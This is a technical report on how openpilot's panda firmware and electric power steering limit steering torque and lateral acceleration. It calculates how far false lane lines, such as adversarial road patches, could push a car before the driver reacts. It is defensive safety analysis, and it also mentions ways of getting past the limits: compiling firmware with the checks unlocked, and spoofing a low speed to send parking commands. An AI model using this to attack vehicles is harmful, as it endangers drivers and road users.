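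Speed matters in practice, although it does not appear in the formula. To reach a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s² at 5 m/s (18 km/h), a car has to follow a curve with a radius of 25 m. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and the same steering ratio, the steering wheel must turn by roughly 90°. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the radius is 900 m and the steering wheel turns by less than 3°, ignoring tyre slip. At the larger angle, friction and suspension geometry resist the motor more, so a given torque produces less lateral acceleration. If the EPS also lowers its torque limit as speed rises, the two effects partly cancel out.

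Slippery roads weaken the protection. As tyres approach the limit of their grip, the distance d shrinks and the steering feels lighter. The same torque can then turn the front wheels further, although the car may slide instead of cornering harder.

Road slope also changes the result. Many roads slope slightly to one side to drain rain. On a 2% slope, gravity adds about 0.2 m/s² towards the lower side. If the torque limit corresponds to 1 m/s² on a level road, the car can reach about 1.2 m/s² downhill but 0.8 m/s² uphill. Where a two-lane road is highest in the middle, a false turn towards the edge is therefore somewhat sharper than one towards oncoming traffic.

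### What comma.ai's steering data show

comma.ai has published a large set of measurements of this relationship, *commaSteeringControl* (2023). It contains about 12,500 hours of driving with openpilot engaged, on hundreds of car models from more than ten brands. Each recording includes the car's speed, the steering command, the lateral acceleration, the sideways slope of the road and the version of the EPS software. It also marks when the driver was pressing on the steering wheel.

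The data give torque as a fraction between −1 and 1, not in newton metres. A value of 1 is the largest command openpilot uses on that car. The EPS may accept more, since openpilot applies its own torque checks. The data can therefore show how sharply a car turns at openpilot's full command, but not how many newton metres its maker allows.

openpilot itself includes a program, torqued, that learns the relationship while the car drives. The program first corrects the measured lateral acceleration for gravity on sloping roads. It then fits a straight line to the corrected values and the steering commands, with a separate allowance for friction. Because the largest command is 1, the slope of the line gives the lateral acceleration to expect at full command, apart from friction. A slope of 2 m/s² means that the car should reach about 2 m/s².

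comma.ai's description of the data does not give that number for individual cars, and it contains several reasons to distrust a ranking of models by it. On some cars the relationship is nonlinear and depends on speed. On many, the EPS smooths the command before carrying it out, so a short burst of full torque has less effect than a long one. In a few models, cars with different versions of the EPS software steer "dramatically" differently, so a test of one car may not apply to another of the same model.

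Ordinary driving is also a poor source of measurements at full command, because a strong system rarely needs its maximum and a weak one needs it in tight bends, where the driver is likely to help. Excluding the moments when the driver presses on the wheel therefore removes much of the most important evidence. Comparing car models would then require extrapolating a line fitted to gentler driving, which could be badly wrong for a car whose response isn't linear. Measurements on a closed track, at several speeds and with a constant full command, would be more convincing.

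### The price of a weak system

The effect of a difference between models is easier to calculate. The table shows the tightest bend that three hypothetical cars could follow on a level road without the driver's help:

| Lateral acceleration at full command | Tightest radius at 20 m/s (72 km/h) | Tightest radius at 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 400 m | 900 m |
| 2 m/s² | 200 m | 450 m |
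| 3 m/s² | about 133 m | 300 m |

If all three cars follow a false lane at maximum steering command, the weakest moves sideways only a third as far as the strongest in the same time. But the weakest would also have to slow to about 17 m/s (62 km/h) for a real 300 m bend that the strongest can follow at 30 m/s.

Becker and colleagues note that a torque limit low enough for the driver to override may also restrict the bends in which lane centering can operate. If drivers often had to help the car through bends, they might keep their hands on the wheel, which would be an advantage in an attack, but they might also decide to buy a car with stronger steering. Carmakers therefore have a commercial reason to permit more torque than the gentlest motorway bends require.

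## What openpilot's safety code checks

openpilot puts a second set of limits in front of those in the power steering. Because comma.ai publishes the code, anyone can follow message by message what a false lane line can and can't make the steering do.

comma.ai's *Safety* page bases these limits on two requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely. The figure of 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for a 1 m deviation belongs to the second requirement. It is a calculation from the lateral limits in ISO 11270, not a measurement on a particular car.

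comma.ai used to word its target differently. In 2018 it required that drivers have at least one second to react to a completely wrong steering command before the car deviated "significantly" from its path. It also wanted drivers to be able to correct the steering with less than 3 Nm of extra torque at the wheel. The newer wording replaces "significantly" with a distance of 1 m, which is more than a RAV4's lane margin on a US highway.

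### Why the checks run on the panda

openpilot's neural network, path planning and display all run on one device behind the windscreen. Software of this size can freeze or crash, and nobody can test a neural network on every possible road. comma.ai therefore classes everything on that device as QM, the category below ASIL A. Its justification is that a supervising driver can correct any bad path.

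The panda is much simpler. Its microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, runs a program written in C. Every steering command from openpilot has to pass through the panda to reach the CAN bus, the wiring that carries messages between the car's control units.

The panda blocks a bad command and doesn't need to compute a better one because, according to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, doing nothing is always a safe option in a Level 2 system. This principle is sound on a straight road but weaker in a bend, where a car that suddenly stops steering runs wide. If the bend requires a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² and the wheels straighten at once, the car is about 1 m off its path after one second. comma.ai recognised this problem in 2018 and asked that drivers also have one second to react after a loss of steering torque, but that is achievable only in gentler bends.

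comma.ai used to keep the safety rules in the panda's own code. They are now in opendbc, an open-source library for reading and controlling cars, which has a separate directory for them. *Welcome to panda*, the introduction to the device's code, explains that comma.ai compiles the rules for each vehicle into the panda's firmware, the program stored on its chip. A new driving model therefore can't loosen them.

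A panda with this firmware starts in a silent mode and sends nothing to the car until openpilot selects a safety mode, according to the project's introduction, *opendbc*. Some modes, including one that lets every message through, are unavailable in the released firmware, but owners can compile a version that has them.

The limits constrain the software, but a determined owner can get around them. comma.ai tries to discourage this with rules for forks, the modified versions of openpilot that other developers publish. According to *Safety*, a fork that changes the safety code may not use the openpilot trademark and must still pass the full set of safety tests, with new tests for whatever it changed. comma.ai bans developers who break these rules, and their users, from its servers, but a banned fork can still steer a car.

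comma.ai has also said that the panda is not an ASIL D device, whereas electronic power steering has to meet that level. The panda is thus an extra layer in front of the EPS and doesn't replace the limits inside it.

### Which messages may pass

The panda checks that the type of message openpilot is sending is on the car's list of permitted messages before it checks any numbers. A 2024 version of the rules for Fords with the factory cruise control listed five messages, one of which carried the steering command.

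The list matters because some cars accept other commands that can turn the steering much harder. Self-parking systems need high torque at walking pace, and some experimenters have used parking commands at higher speeds by sending the EPS a false low speed. comma.ai's staff tried this in a Prius on a closed airstrip, and the one who wrote about it thought the car would roll over. Limits on ordinary lane-keeping commands would not protect the car if openpilot could send parking commands instead.

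The Ford rules apply the same idea within a message. Ford's steering message has fields for curvature, the rate at which curvature changes, and the car's offset and angle from a path. In the 2024 version, the panda had a limit only for curvature and blocked any message in which any of the other three fields was nonzero, so openpilot had to steer with curvature alone.

### The torque check, in order

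Many cars, including most Toyotas that openpilot supports, accept steering commands as torque values. The panda runs a series of checks on each torque command, which must pass all of them.

The panda tracks whether control is allowed in a variable called `controls_allowed`. It becomes true when the driver switches on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or brakes. While it is false, the panda blocks every nonzero torque command. In early versions, pressing the accelerator also cancelled control, but in newer versions this is a setting. If the car steers the wrong way and the driver responds by accelerating, openpilot may therefore still steer against them.

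The code checks that the steering torque is within a maximum. On Toyotas the limit is 1500 in either direction, in Toyota's own units, not newton metres. The electric power steering (EPS) ignores larger commands. The limit can depend on the car and its speed. For example, *openpilot 0.9.9* lists an increase in low-speed torque on Rivians to improve their turns.

The safety code checks whether the torque command has risen too fast since the last message. The 2024 rules for Toyotas allowed a rise of 15 units per message. At 100 messages a second, the command needed at least one second to go from zero to its maximum. An earlier version required 1.5 seconds.

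The panda restricts decreases in torque less than increases and lets a command drop from any value to zero in one message, because less torque is always acceptable under the principle of doing nothing. openpilot itself reduces the torque by at most 25 units per message to keep the steering smooth. If a false lane has raised the command to 1500, openpilot therefore needs 0.6 seconds to return it to zero, even if the camera has already detected the true lane again.

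**Has the torque risen too fast in real time?** A limit per message protects the car only if messages arrive at the normal rate. A fault that sent 1,000 messages a second could raise the torque ten times as fast without exceeding that limit. The panda also compares each command with a reference value that it updates about every quarter of a second. On Toyotas, the torque may exceed this value by at most 450 units. This allows a rise of 1,800 units per second, a fifth more than the per-message limit allows at the normal message rate, so small timing errors don't cause false alarms. A misdirection attack doesn't change the message rate, so this check has no effect on it.

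**Is the driver steering the other way?** Some cars, such as those from General Motors, have a rule that lowers the permitted torque when the driver opposes it. In the 2024 code, GM's maximum command was 300, which corresponds to 3 Nm, so one unit is a hundredth of a newton metre. If the driver opposes the motor with a torque of d in the same units, the permitted command is

300 + 4 × (65 − d), but never more than 300 or less than 0

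The first 0.65 Nm of torque from the driver doesn't reduce the permitted command, so a hand resting on the wheel doesn't weaken the steering. The permitted command falls to 160 when the driver applies 1 Nm, and to zero at 1.4 Nm. On a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 m, 1.4 Nm requires a pull of about 7 N, a small fraction of the 50 N that Regulation 79 allows.

The torque can fall gradually. If the last command was above the new limit, each following command must be at least 15 units lower than the one before until it is back within the limit. GM cars receive about 33 steering messages a second, so a full command of 300 can take 0.6 seconds to fade. The driver can easily overpower 3 Nm in the meantime. This rule helps a lot, but only if the driver has noticed a wrong turn and is already correcting it.

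**Does the command exceed what the motor is delivering?** The Toyota rules use this comparison instead of the GM one. The EPS reports the motor's torque, and the command may exceed it by at most 350. If the gap is larger, each command must be at least 25 lower than the last until the gap has closed. Without this rule, openpilot could keep raising the command while something held the motor back, and the torque might surge when the obstacle disappeared.

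The comparison also protects a driver who resists the steering command. When the driver pulls hard the other way, the power steering helps them, so the motor's torque falls or changes direction. The permitted command then falls towards 350, less than a quarter of the maximum. If nobody is holding the wheel, the motor normally follows the command closely. At 15 units per message, the command takes 0.23 seconds to get 350 units ahead of a motor that isn't responding, so an ordinary delay won't trigger the rule.

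### A Toyota, message by message

The following sequence uses the 2024 constants for a Toyota. openpilot has control, the last command was zero, and the motor is following closely.

| Message | Commanded torque | Highest permitted torque | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | Passes |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | Passes |
| 3 | 60 | 45 | Blocked |
| 4 | 45 | 15 | Blocked |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | Passes |

The command in message 3 is 30 higher than the last one, twice the permitted step. The panda discards the whole message instead of reducing the command to 45, so the EPS never receives it. The panda also resets its record of the last command to zero. Message 4 therefore fails, even though 45 would have been acceptable one message earlier, and openpilot has to start again near zero.

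openpilot's own limiter, which acts before the panda, is more forgiving: it shortens a step that is too large instead of blocking it.

Now suppose the last command was 600 but the motor is delivering only 200. The usual step limit would allow 615, but the limit based on the motor's torque allows only 550. Since the code never requires the command to fall by more than 25 at a time, the panda accepts 575 and blocks 590.

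In a misdirection attack, openpilot's limiter converts even a very sharp false turn into torque commands of 15, 30, 45 and so on, all of which pass the safety checks. Sato and colleagues' dirty road patch needed 0.91 seconds on average. In that time, a Toyota under the 2024 rules could reach 91% of its maximum torque, compared with 61% under the earlier rise time of 1.5 seconds. The cars in that experiment had different limits, so the comparison shows only how much the rise time matters. A slower rise would hamper an attack but also make openpilot slower to respond to real bends.

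The torque check doesn't use lateral acceleration, so the panda doesn't enforce the 0.9-second figure on a Toyota with torque steering. The figure holds only if the developers chose constants that keep that particular car within the standard.

### Cars steered by angle or curvature

Other cars accept a steering angle or a curvature, which lets the panda estimate the car's path. The older rules made little use of this. They limited how much the angle could change per message and allowed smaller changes at higher speeds.

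On Toyotas with angle steering, the 2024 code let openpilot increase the steering wheel angle by up to 0.3° per message at 5 m/s and 0.15° at 25 m/s or more. At 50 messages a second, the higher-speed limit is 7.5° per second. The developers estimated that this produces a lateral jerk of about 2 m/s³ at 75 mph (121 km/h). A calculation from geometry alone, using their steering ratio of 13.7 and a wheelbase of 2.7 m, gives almost twice as much. The difference is mostly due to tyre slip. At high speed the tyres don't roll exactly in the direction they point, so the car turns less than it would without slip.

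For Fords, the 2024 rules allowed the curvature to rise by 0.0001 per metre with each message at 25 m/s or more. At 20 messages a second, this allows a lateral jerk of 1.25 m/s³ at 25 m/s and 2.45 m/s³ at 35 m/s, because lateral acceleration for a given curvature grows with the square of speed. The maximum curvature of 0.02 per metre, a bend with a radius of 50 m, gave no protection on a motorway, because at 30 m/s it corresponds to a lateral acceleration of 18 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can provide.

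Above 10 m/s, the Ford rules also required the commanded curvature to stay within 0.002 per metre of the car's measured curvature, a difference of 1.8 m/s² in lateral acceleration at 30 m/s. But as the car began to turn, its measured curvature rose and the permitted command rose with it, so this rule did not limit how sharply the car could eventually turn.

In June 2025 comma.ai introduced a better check with its support for Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. According to *openpilot 0.9.9*, the redesigned check applies the same limits on lateral acceleration and jerk at all speeds, and the newer RAV4, Fords and Nissans were to move to it soon.

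The check needs a vehicle model, a set of equations that predicts how a car responds to its steering. In a simple version, the steering wheel angle δ that holds a curvature κ at speed v is

δ = κ × i × L × (1 + K × v²)

where i is the steering ratio, L is the wheelbase and K describes how much the car's response weakens with speed because of tyre slip. Since lateral acceleration is κ × v², the panda can divide the permitted acceleration by v² to find the largest curvature and then convert it into an angle. The same calculation with jerk gives the largest change of angle.

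The 2025 code sets both limits at about 3.6, in m/s² for acceleration and in m/s³ for jerk. For an illustrative car with a steering ratio of 15, a wheelbase of 2.7 m and K = 0.0008 s²/m², this gives:

| Speed | Largest steering wheel angle | Largest change per message, at 50 messages a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | about 90° | 1.8° |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | about 28° | 0.55° |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | about 16° | 0.32° |

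The limits on lateral acceleration and on its rate of change have the same numerical value, so going from straight ahead to the sharpest permitted turn takes one second at any speed. Regulation 79 sets a lower acceleration limit of 3 m/s² but allows the car to reach it in 0.6 seconds.

The extra 0.6 m/s² allows for road slope. Engineers usually tilt fast bends towards the inside, so gravity helps hold the car in the bend and its occupants feel less sideways force. The code assumes a 6% slope, which contributes about 0.6 m/s². On such a road, the occupants of a car following a curve at 3.6 m/s² feel only about 3 m/s².

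The panda applies this allowance everywhere because it does not receive the road's actual roll, or sideways tilt. openpilot's main software does estimate roll, and the 2024 *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model* takes it as an input along with steering angle and speed. On a flat, straight road, where a false lane line is most dangerous, the panda's check therefore permits a turn 20% sharper than the 3 m/s² in ISO 11270 would allow. A stricter designer could subtract the allowance instead of adding it, but the check would then block legitimate steering in banked bends.

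These checks depend on a correct speed. If the panda used 15 m/s for a car travelling at 30 m/s, it would permit four times the intended lateral acceleration, or somewhat less after tyre slip. To catch such errors in Ford cars, the panda compares speed readings from two different parts of the car and withdraws permission to steer if they differ by more than 2 m/s.

### The excessive actuation check

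The panda checks commands, so it would not detect a car turning much harder than expected from its commands, for example because of a fault in the EPS or a wrong value in the vehicle model. openpilot separately checks the car's measured motion. *Safety* mentions these "excessive actuation checks" only in the rules for forks, which must not disable or weaken them.

In the 2025 code, openpilot multiplies the car's speed by its measured yaw rate to get the lateral acceleration, then corrects the result for road slope. If the corrected acceleration stays above 6 m/s², twice the limit in ISO 11270, for a quarter of a second while openpilot is steering and the driver is not, openpilot treats it as a fault. To avoid false alarms, the check ignores the first second after openpilot takes over the steering or the driver stops pressing on the wheel.

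This check runs on the main device, not the panda, and its threshold of 6 m/s² is well above anything the other limits should permit. It is meant to detect when those limits have failed on a particular car. A misdirection attack that works within the limits stays far below the threshold, so it would not trigger the check.

### How comma.ai tests the limits

A mistake as small as a misplaced minus sign in the code could disable a safety limit. *opendbc* describes automatic tests that run whenever a developer changes the code. The most direct are unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Every supported car variant has its own set of unit tests.

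One of the 2024 Ford tests steps through speeds from 0 to almost 40 m/s in increments of 0.5 m/s. At each speed, it sends commands that change the curvature by slightly less and slightly more than the permitted amount, to both left and right. It checks that the safety code accepts the commands within the limit and blocks those beyond it. Another test feeds in pairs of speed readings and checks that the code withdraws permission to steer when the two readings differ too much.

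comma.ai requires these tests to execute every line of the safety code. That is a demanding standard for an open-source project, although it doesn't mean that the tests cover every combination of speed, torque and timing. Other tools search the code for common programming errors and for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for safer C programs that the car industry uses. comma.ai checks the MISRA tool as well, with mutation tests, which introduce deliberate errors to see whether the tool finds them. According to *Welcome to panda*, a further set of tests runs on real pandas of every current type and includes additional checks of the safety rules.

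The tests show that the code enforces the limits its developers chose. Only driving a given Toyota can show whether a limit of 1500 keeps it within 3 m/s². When comma.ai developed the panda's limits, it used what it calls injection testing, in which engineers deliberately send wrong commands to a car. A published table of the resulting lateral accelerations for each car would be the most useful evidence for the 0.9-second figure.

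In 2026 comma.ai added a tool that measures a car's normal steering response. On a straight, level road at 20 and 30 mph, openpilot commands a few small manoeuvres, the largest reaching 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration, and records how closely the car follows. A Tesla Model Y followed the commands well, while a Kia EV6 lagged because its steering could not turn quickly enough. The tool isn't meant to test a car at its limits.

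### What the code has no information about

The panda's inputs are a few readings from the car, such as speed, steering torque or angle, the brake pedal and the state of cruise control. None of them gives the position of the lane. A comparison with a map or a second camera might show that a road is straight when an attack makes it appear to bend, but the panda has neither.

The safety code also keeps very little history. To check a torque command, it uses the previous command, a reference value less than about a quarter of a second old and a few recent measurements. It does not add up how far the car has turned or moved sideways. Two seconds of steady steering to the left on a straight road takes a few hundred messages at most, and each is acceptable when compared with the one before.

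A longer record would not solve the problem by itself, because a long motorway bend can also require steering in one direction for half a minute. The panda would need its own evidence about the road to distinguish such a bend from an attack. It would then depend on perception, which comma.ai deliberately kept out of the safety code.

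## Calculating how far a limited car moves before the driver acts

Neither openpilot's safety code nor Regulation 79's lane-keeping rules track how far a car has moved sideways. But the distance a car would move in the worst false turn they permit can be calculated from the limits they set, then compared with the lane margin. Results below without a named source were calculated for this report from stated assumptions, not measured on a car.

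### The displacement formula

Suppose a false lane line appears on a straight road and the car follows it as sharply as its limits allow. Its lateral acceleration rises from zero at a constant jerk j until it reaches the ceiling a, which takes a time t₁ = a/j, and then stays there. Adding up the acceleration over time gives the sideways speed, and adding up the speed gives the displacement y. While the acceleration is rising,

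y = jt³/6

and once it has reached the ceiling,

y = jt₁³/6 + (jt₁²/2)(t − t₁) + a(t − t₁)²/2

The first term of the second equation is the distance the car has moved sideways by the time its acceleration reaches the ceiling. The car's sideways speed at that point is jt₁²/2, which produces the second term, and the constant acceleration afterwards produces the third.

From t₁ onward, the sideways speed is a(t − t₁/2). A car that drove straight for t₁/2 and then immediately turned at full acceleration would have the same sideways speed and almost the same displacement. The jerk limit therefore effectively gives the driver a/(2j) more seconds to act, which is 0.3 seconds for an acceleration ceiling of 3 m/s² and a jerk limit of 5 m/s³.

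The car's forward speed does not appear in the formula. At a given lateral acceleration and jerk, a car takes the same time to leave its lane at 15 m/s as at 30 m/s, although it covers twice as much road at the higher speed.

The formula assumes a level road, a constant speed and a car that starts in the middle of its lane, parallel to the lines. It also assumes that the steering carries out commands without delay, that nobody is holding the wheel, and that the attack keeps the car at its limits throughout. Few real attacks would keep it there, so the result is close to a worst case for a given pair of limits.

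The calculation treats "sideways" as a fixed direction even though the car is turning, which slightly overstates the displacement. After 2.5 seconds with the limits above, the error is about 3 cm at 30 m/s and 25 cm at 10 m/s. Real tyres and suspension add further errors. Sato and colleagues, who used a simple motion model to design their patches, cite average position errors of about 0.08 m for such a model at ten steps a second. The second decimal place in the results below is therefore useful for comparing limits but not for predicting where a particular car will be.

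### A false turn at Regulation 79's limits

With a lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s² and a jerk of 5 m/s³, the car reaches the limit after 0.6 seconds. By then it has moved 0.18 m sideways and is travelling sideways at 0.9 m/s. It crosses the 0.285 m margin of a local road after 0.70 seconds and the 0.735 m margin of a highway after 0.98 seconds. After 2.5 seconds, the reaction time that Sato and colleagues took from a Californian drivers' handbook, it has moved about 7.3 m, or two highway lanes.

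These times apply to the middle of the car. The front corner reaches the line sooner because a turning car points towards it. If the front of the car is 2.2 m ahead of its centre of gravity, then at 30 m/s the corner crosses the highway line after about 0.91 seconds instead of 0.98. A car that has already drifted towards the line has even less time. Chen and colleagues recorded 0.44 m from the line as one of the distances in simulation without any attack, and from there even the middle of the car crosses in 0.81 seconds.

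*Safety* doesn't show the calculation behind openpilot's figure of 0.9 seconds for a deviation of 1 m, but the formula also helps to interpret it. A car with a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² from the first instant would move 1 m sideways in 0.82 seconds. If the acceleration instead rose from zero to 3 m/s² at 5 m/s³, the car would take 1.10 seconds, so comma.ai's figure lies between the two.

One possible explanation is that the jerk limit is only a half-second average, which lets acceleration build up unevenly. In the worst case, lateral acceleration would jump to 2.5 m/s² immediately and to 3 m/s² half a second later, moving the car 1 m in 0.88 seconds. That is close to comma.ai's figure of 0.9, but comma.ai may have calculated it another way. No power steering can turn the wheels instantly, so a real car would take somewhat longer. With the same uneven build-up, the car would cross the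 highway line in 0.76 seconds and the local-road line in 0.48.

The limits in openpilot's 2025 code, about 3.6 m/s² and 3.6 m/s³, allow more lateral acceleration than Regulation 79 but make it build up more slowly. A car at these limits crosses the highway line after 1.07 seconds, 0.09 seconds later than a car at the regulation's limits with a steady jerk. By 2.5 seconds this advantage is gone, and both cars have moved about 7.3 m sideways.

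In the first second, the jerk limit affects how far the car moves more than a high lateral acceleration ceiling does. In February 2020 AVERE proposed a ceiling of 4 m/s² at 60 km/h, falling linearly to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the jerk limit had stayed at 5 m/s³, a car at 4 m/s² would have crossed a 0.735 m margin only 0.02 seconds sooner than one at 3 m/s², and a 0.285 m margin at practically the same moment. The higher ceiling would have made more difference if the driver reacted late, since after 2.5 seconds the car would have moved 8.9 m sideways instead of 7.3 m.

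### What a lower ceiling achieves

The next table shows the displacement at the end of three takeover times, always with a jerk of 5 m/s³.

| Ceiling | After 1.0 s | After 1.5 s | After 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.41 m | 0.98 m | 2.88 m |
| 2 m/s² | 0.65 m | 1.70 m | 5.30 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.78 m | 2.21 m | 7.31 m |

With a ceiling of 1 or 2 m/s², a driver who takes over after one second finds the car still inside a highway lane. But the car is already moving towards the line, and the driver has to stop that motion. If the driver steers back with a constant lateral acceleration a_driver, a car with a sideways speed v needs a further distance of

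v²/(2a_driver)

Suppose the driver corrects at 3 m/s², as hard as the regulation ever lets lane keeping turn. The car's greatest displacement is then:

| Ceiling | Takeover after 1.0 s | Takeover after 1.5 s | Takeover after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.54 m | 1.31 m | 3.84 m |
| 2 m/s² | 1.08 m | 2.83 m | 8.83 m |
| 3 m/s² | 1.52 m | 4.37 m | 14.57 m |

Only one of the nine combinations keeps the car within a highway lane, and none does on a local road.

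Even this table understates the displacement, because a driver can't reverse the steering instantly. With a ceiling of 3 m/s² and a takeover after one second, the driver might need 0.6 seconds to swing the lateral acceleration evenly from 3 m/s² one way to 3 m/s² the other. The car would move another 1.44 m during the swing, and its greatest displacement would almost double to 2.96 m.

### The trade-off with real bends

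How low would the ceiling have to be for a driver who takes 2.5 seconds? At such low accelerations the build-up is so short that a rough calculation can ignore it. The displacement during the takeover time plus the distance needed to stop the sideways motion must equal the highway margin:

a × 2.5²/2 + (2.5a)²/(2 × 3) = 0.735 m

The solution is a ceiling of about 0.22 m/s², and including the jerk limit hardly changes it. At 30 m/s, a car with this ceiling can follow only bends with a radius of more than about 4 km. On many motorways the driver would have to help in almost every bend. Shorter takeover times allow more usable values. The build-up matters more there, so the table includes the jerk limit of 5 m/s³:

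| Takeover time | Highest ceiling that keeps the car within 0.735 m | Tightest bend at 20 m/s | Tightest bend at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1.35 m/s² | 300 m | 670 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.59 m/s² | 680 m | 1,500 m |
| 2.5 s | 0.22 m/s² | 1,800 m | 4,000 m |

The central difficulty in using a steering limit as a defence is that displacement grows roughly with the square of the takeover time. If a driver needs twice as long to take over, the lateral acceleration ceiling must be several times lower, and the radius of the tightest bend the car can follow grows in the same proportion. The problem is worse on a local road, where keeping the car within a 0.285 m margin with a takeover time of 2.5 seconds requires a ceiling of about 0.09 m/s². At 20 m/s, that ceiling rules out every bend with a radius below about 4.5 km.

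A more forceful correction by the driver would raise the ceiling only slightly, because almost all the displacement happens before the correction begins. Even if the driver could stop the sideways motion instantly, the highway ceiling for 2.5 seconds would rise only from 0.22 to 0.24 m/s².

UNECE requires a declared ceiling of at least 0.8 m/s² between 100 and 130 km/h, so a carmaker could not choose 0.22 m/s² for lane keeping on a motorway. With a ceiling of 0.8 m/s², a driver who corrects at 3 m/s² has to start within 1.28 seconds to stay inside the highway line. With the highest permitted ceiling, 3 m/s², the driver has to start within 0.78 seconds. Choosing the lowest permitted ceiling instead of the highest therefore gives the driver half a second more.

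Lowering the jerk limit seems a better trade-off than lowering the acceleration ceiling. With a ceiling of 3 m/s² and a jerk limit of 1 m/s³, the deadline for the same driver is 1.48 seconds, which is later than with the lowest legal ceiling. The car can still follow a 300 m bend at 30 m/s. After 2.5 seconds without a correction, it has moved 2.6 m sideways instead of 7.3 m.

Road design makes this less of a drawback than it sounds. The University of Illinois' *TAM 212*, an introductory course in dynamics, explains that a car driving from a straight directly onto a circular arc would undergo a sudden, uncomfortable and possibly dangerous sideways acceleration. A transition curve between the straight and the arc lets the acceleration build up gradually. If it builds up at 1 m/s³, a car travelling at 30 m/s reaches 3 m/s² over 90 m of road.

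A car with a strict jerk limit would still struggle on shorter transitions. It would also respond slowly to gusts and to its own errors, and if the limit applied in both directions, it would take longer to straighten up after a false turn. The limit could not be used to distinguish false turns from real ones by shape, because they can follow the same curve. At constant speed, a constant jerk takes a car along an Euler spiral, whose curvature increases steadily with distance, and road engineers use this spiral for transitions.

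### Inside and outside of a bend

A limit on lateral acceleration is equally strict to the left and to the right on a straight road, but not in a bend, where the car must already accelerate towards the inside to stay in its lane.

A bend with a radius of 900 m requires a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s² at 30 m/s. With a ceiling of 3 m/s², a false line can make the car turn in by up to 2 m/s² more than the bend requires, or steer the opposite way at up to 3 m/s², a difference of 4 m/s² towards the outside. In general, if the bend requires b and the ceiling is a, the car can deviate at up to a − b towards the inside and a + b towards the outside.

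| The bend requires | Deviation to the inside after 2.5 s | Deviation to the outside after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight road) | 7.3 m | 7.3 m |
| 1 m/s² | 5.3 m | 8.9 m |
| 2 m/s² | 2.9 m | 10.2 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0 m | 11.2 m |

The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ initially reduces the difference between how far the car can deviate to the inside and to the outside of a bend. On the bend that requires 1 m/s², the car deviates by 0.65 m to the inside or 0.83 m to the outside in the first second.

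The outside of a bend is often the more dangerous side. Where people drive on the right, the outside of a right-hand bend on a two-lane road is the oncoming lane. In a left-hand bend, it is the edge of the road, where there may be a ditch or barrier.

An attacker can exploit this without a violent turn by making a bend look straight. The steering command then falls towards zero, which is within every ceiling, and a car that should be turning at 2 m/s² accelerates outwards at 2 m/s² relative to its lane. If the steering straightens at once, as the panda's torque rules allow, the car crosses the highway line in 0.86 seconds. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ on the decrease, it would take 1.05 seconds.

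### Converting an angle rate into jerk

Many systems limit how fast the steering wheel turns and have no explicit jerk limit. The openpilot version that Sato and colleagues attacked allowed 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, or 25° per second. To find the corresponding jerk, divide the steering wheel's rate by the steering ratio i to get the rate at the front wheels, then by the wheelbase L to get the rate of change of curvature. Multiplying by speed squared turns curvature into lateral acceleration, so

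j = v² × r/(i × L)

where r is the steering wheel's rate in radians per second. For 25° per second, r is 0.436. The table uses a steering ratio of 15 and a wheelbase of 2.7 m:

| Speed | Jerk without tyre slip | Jerk with moderate tyre slip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.1 m/s³ | 1.0 m/s³ |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 4.3 m/s³ | 3.3 m/s³ |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 9.7 m/s³ | 5.6 m/s³ |

If the tyres don't slip, a fixed angle rate that is gentle at town speeds produces almost twice the average lateral jerk that Regulation 79 allows at 30 m/s. The last column accounts for slip by dividing each value by 1 + 0.0008 × v², the same illustrative correction used for openpilot's angle limits.

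Without a separate ceiling, the jerk would continue as long as the wheel kept turning. At 30 m/s and 25° per second, the car would cross the highway line after 0.77 seconds without slip, or 0.92 seconds with it. Sato and colleagues' average attack time of just under 0.91 seconds is similar, which suggests their patches used much of the permitted steering rate.

The conversion also provides a check on their estimate that a single false camera frame moves the car by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph. If the wheel turns evenly by 1.25° during the 50 milliseconds of one frame, a car with the dimensions above moves 0.09 mm. Under the more cautious assumption that the whole 1.25° applies from the start of the frame, it moves 0.27 mm, which fits their estimate.

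The correction for slip assumes that the car has settled into its new curve. *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model* also includes equations for the motion before that, which treat the car's sideways speed and rate of rotation as separate quantities that depend on its mass, its resistance to rotation and the stiffness of its tyres. A real car's lateral acceleration lags briefly behind a quick turn of the wheel, so these jerk values are estimates of the commanded jerk, and the car's actual motion is a little smoother.

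### Limits relative to the road's curvature

The trade-off arises because a fixed ceiling has to leave room for the tightest bend the car is meant to follow, even on a straight road. One reply is to limit only the difference between the car's lateral acceleration and the one the road requires:

|a − v² × κ| ≤ Δ

Here κ is the expected curvature of the road and Δ is the permitted difference. With a Δ of 0.22 m/s², a car could follow a bend of 300 m radius at 30 m/s, but a false line could not steer it out of a highway lane before a driver with a takeover time of 2.5 seconds brought it back. The car would be equally protected against drifting to the inside or the outside of a bend, and an attacker could no longer force it out of its lane by making a bend look straight. Regulation 79 already uses a limit of this form for lane changes, with a Δ of 1 m/s². For lane keeping, that value would leave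 the driver 1.15 seconds to start correcting.

The defence then depends on κ. If κ comes from the camera that detects the lane, an attack that makes the lane appear to bend also shifts the limit. κ has to come from a source that paint on the road can't change, such as a stored map combined with satellite positioning, and it has to be very accurate. At 30 m/s, a Δ of 0.22 m/s² corresponds to a curvature of 0.00024 per metre, so mistaking a straight road for a bend of 4 km radius would use up the entire allowance.

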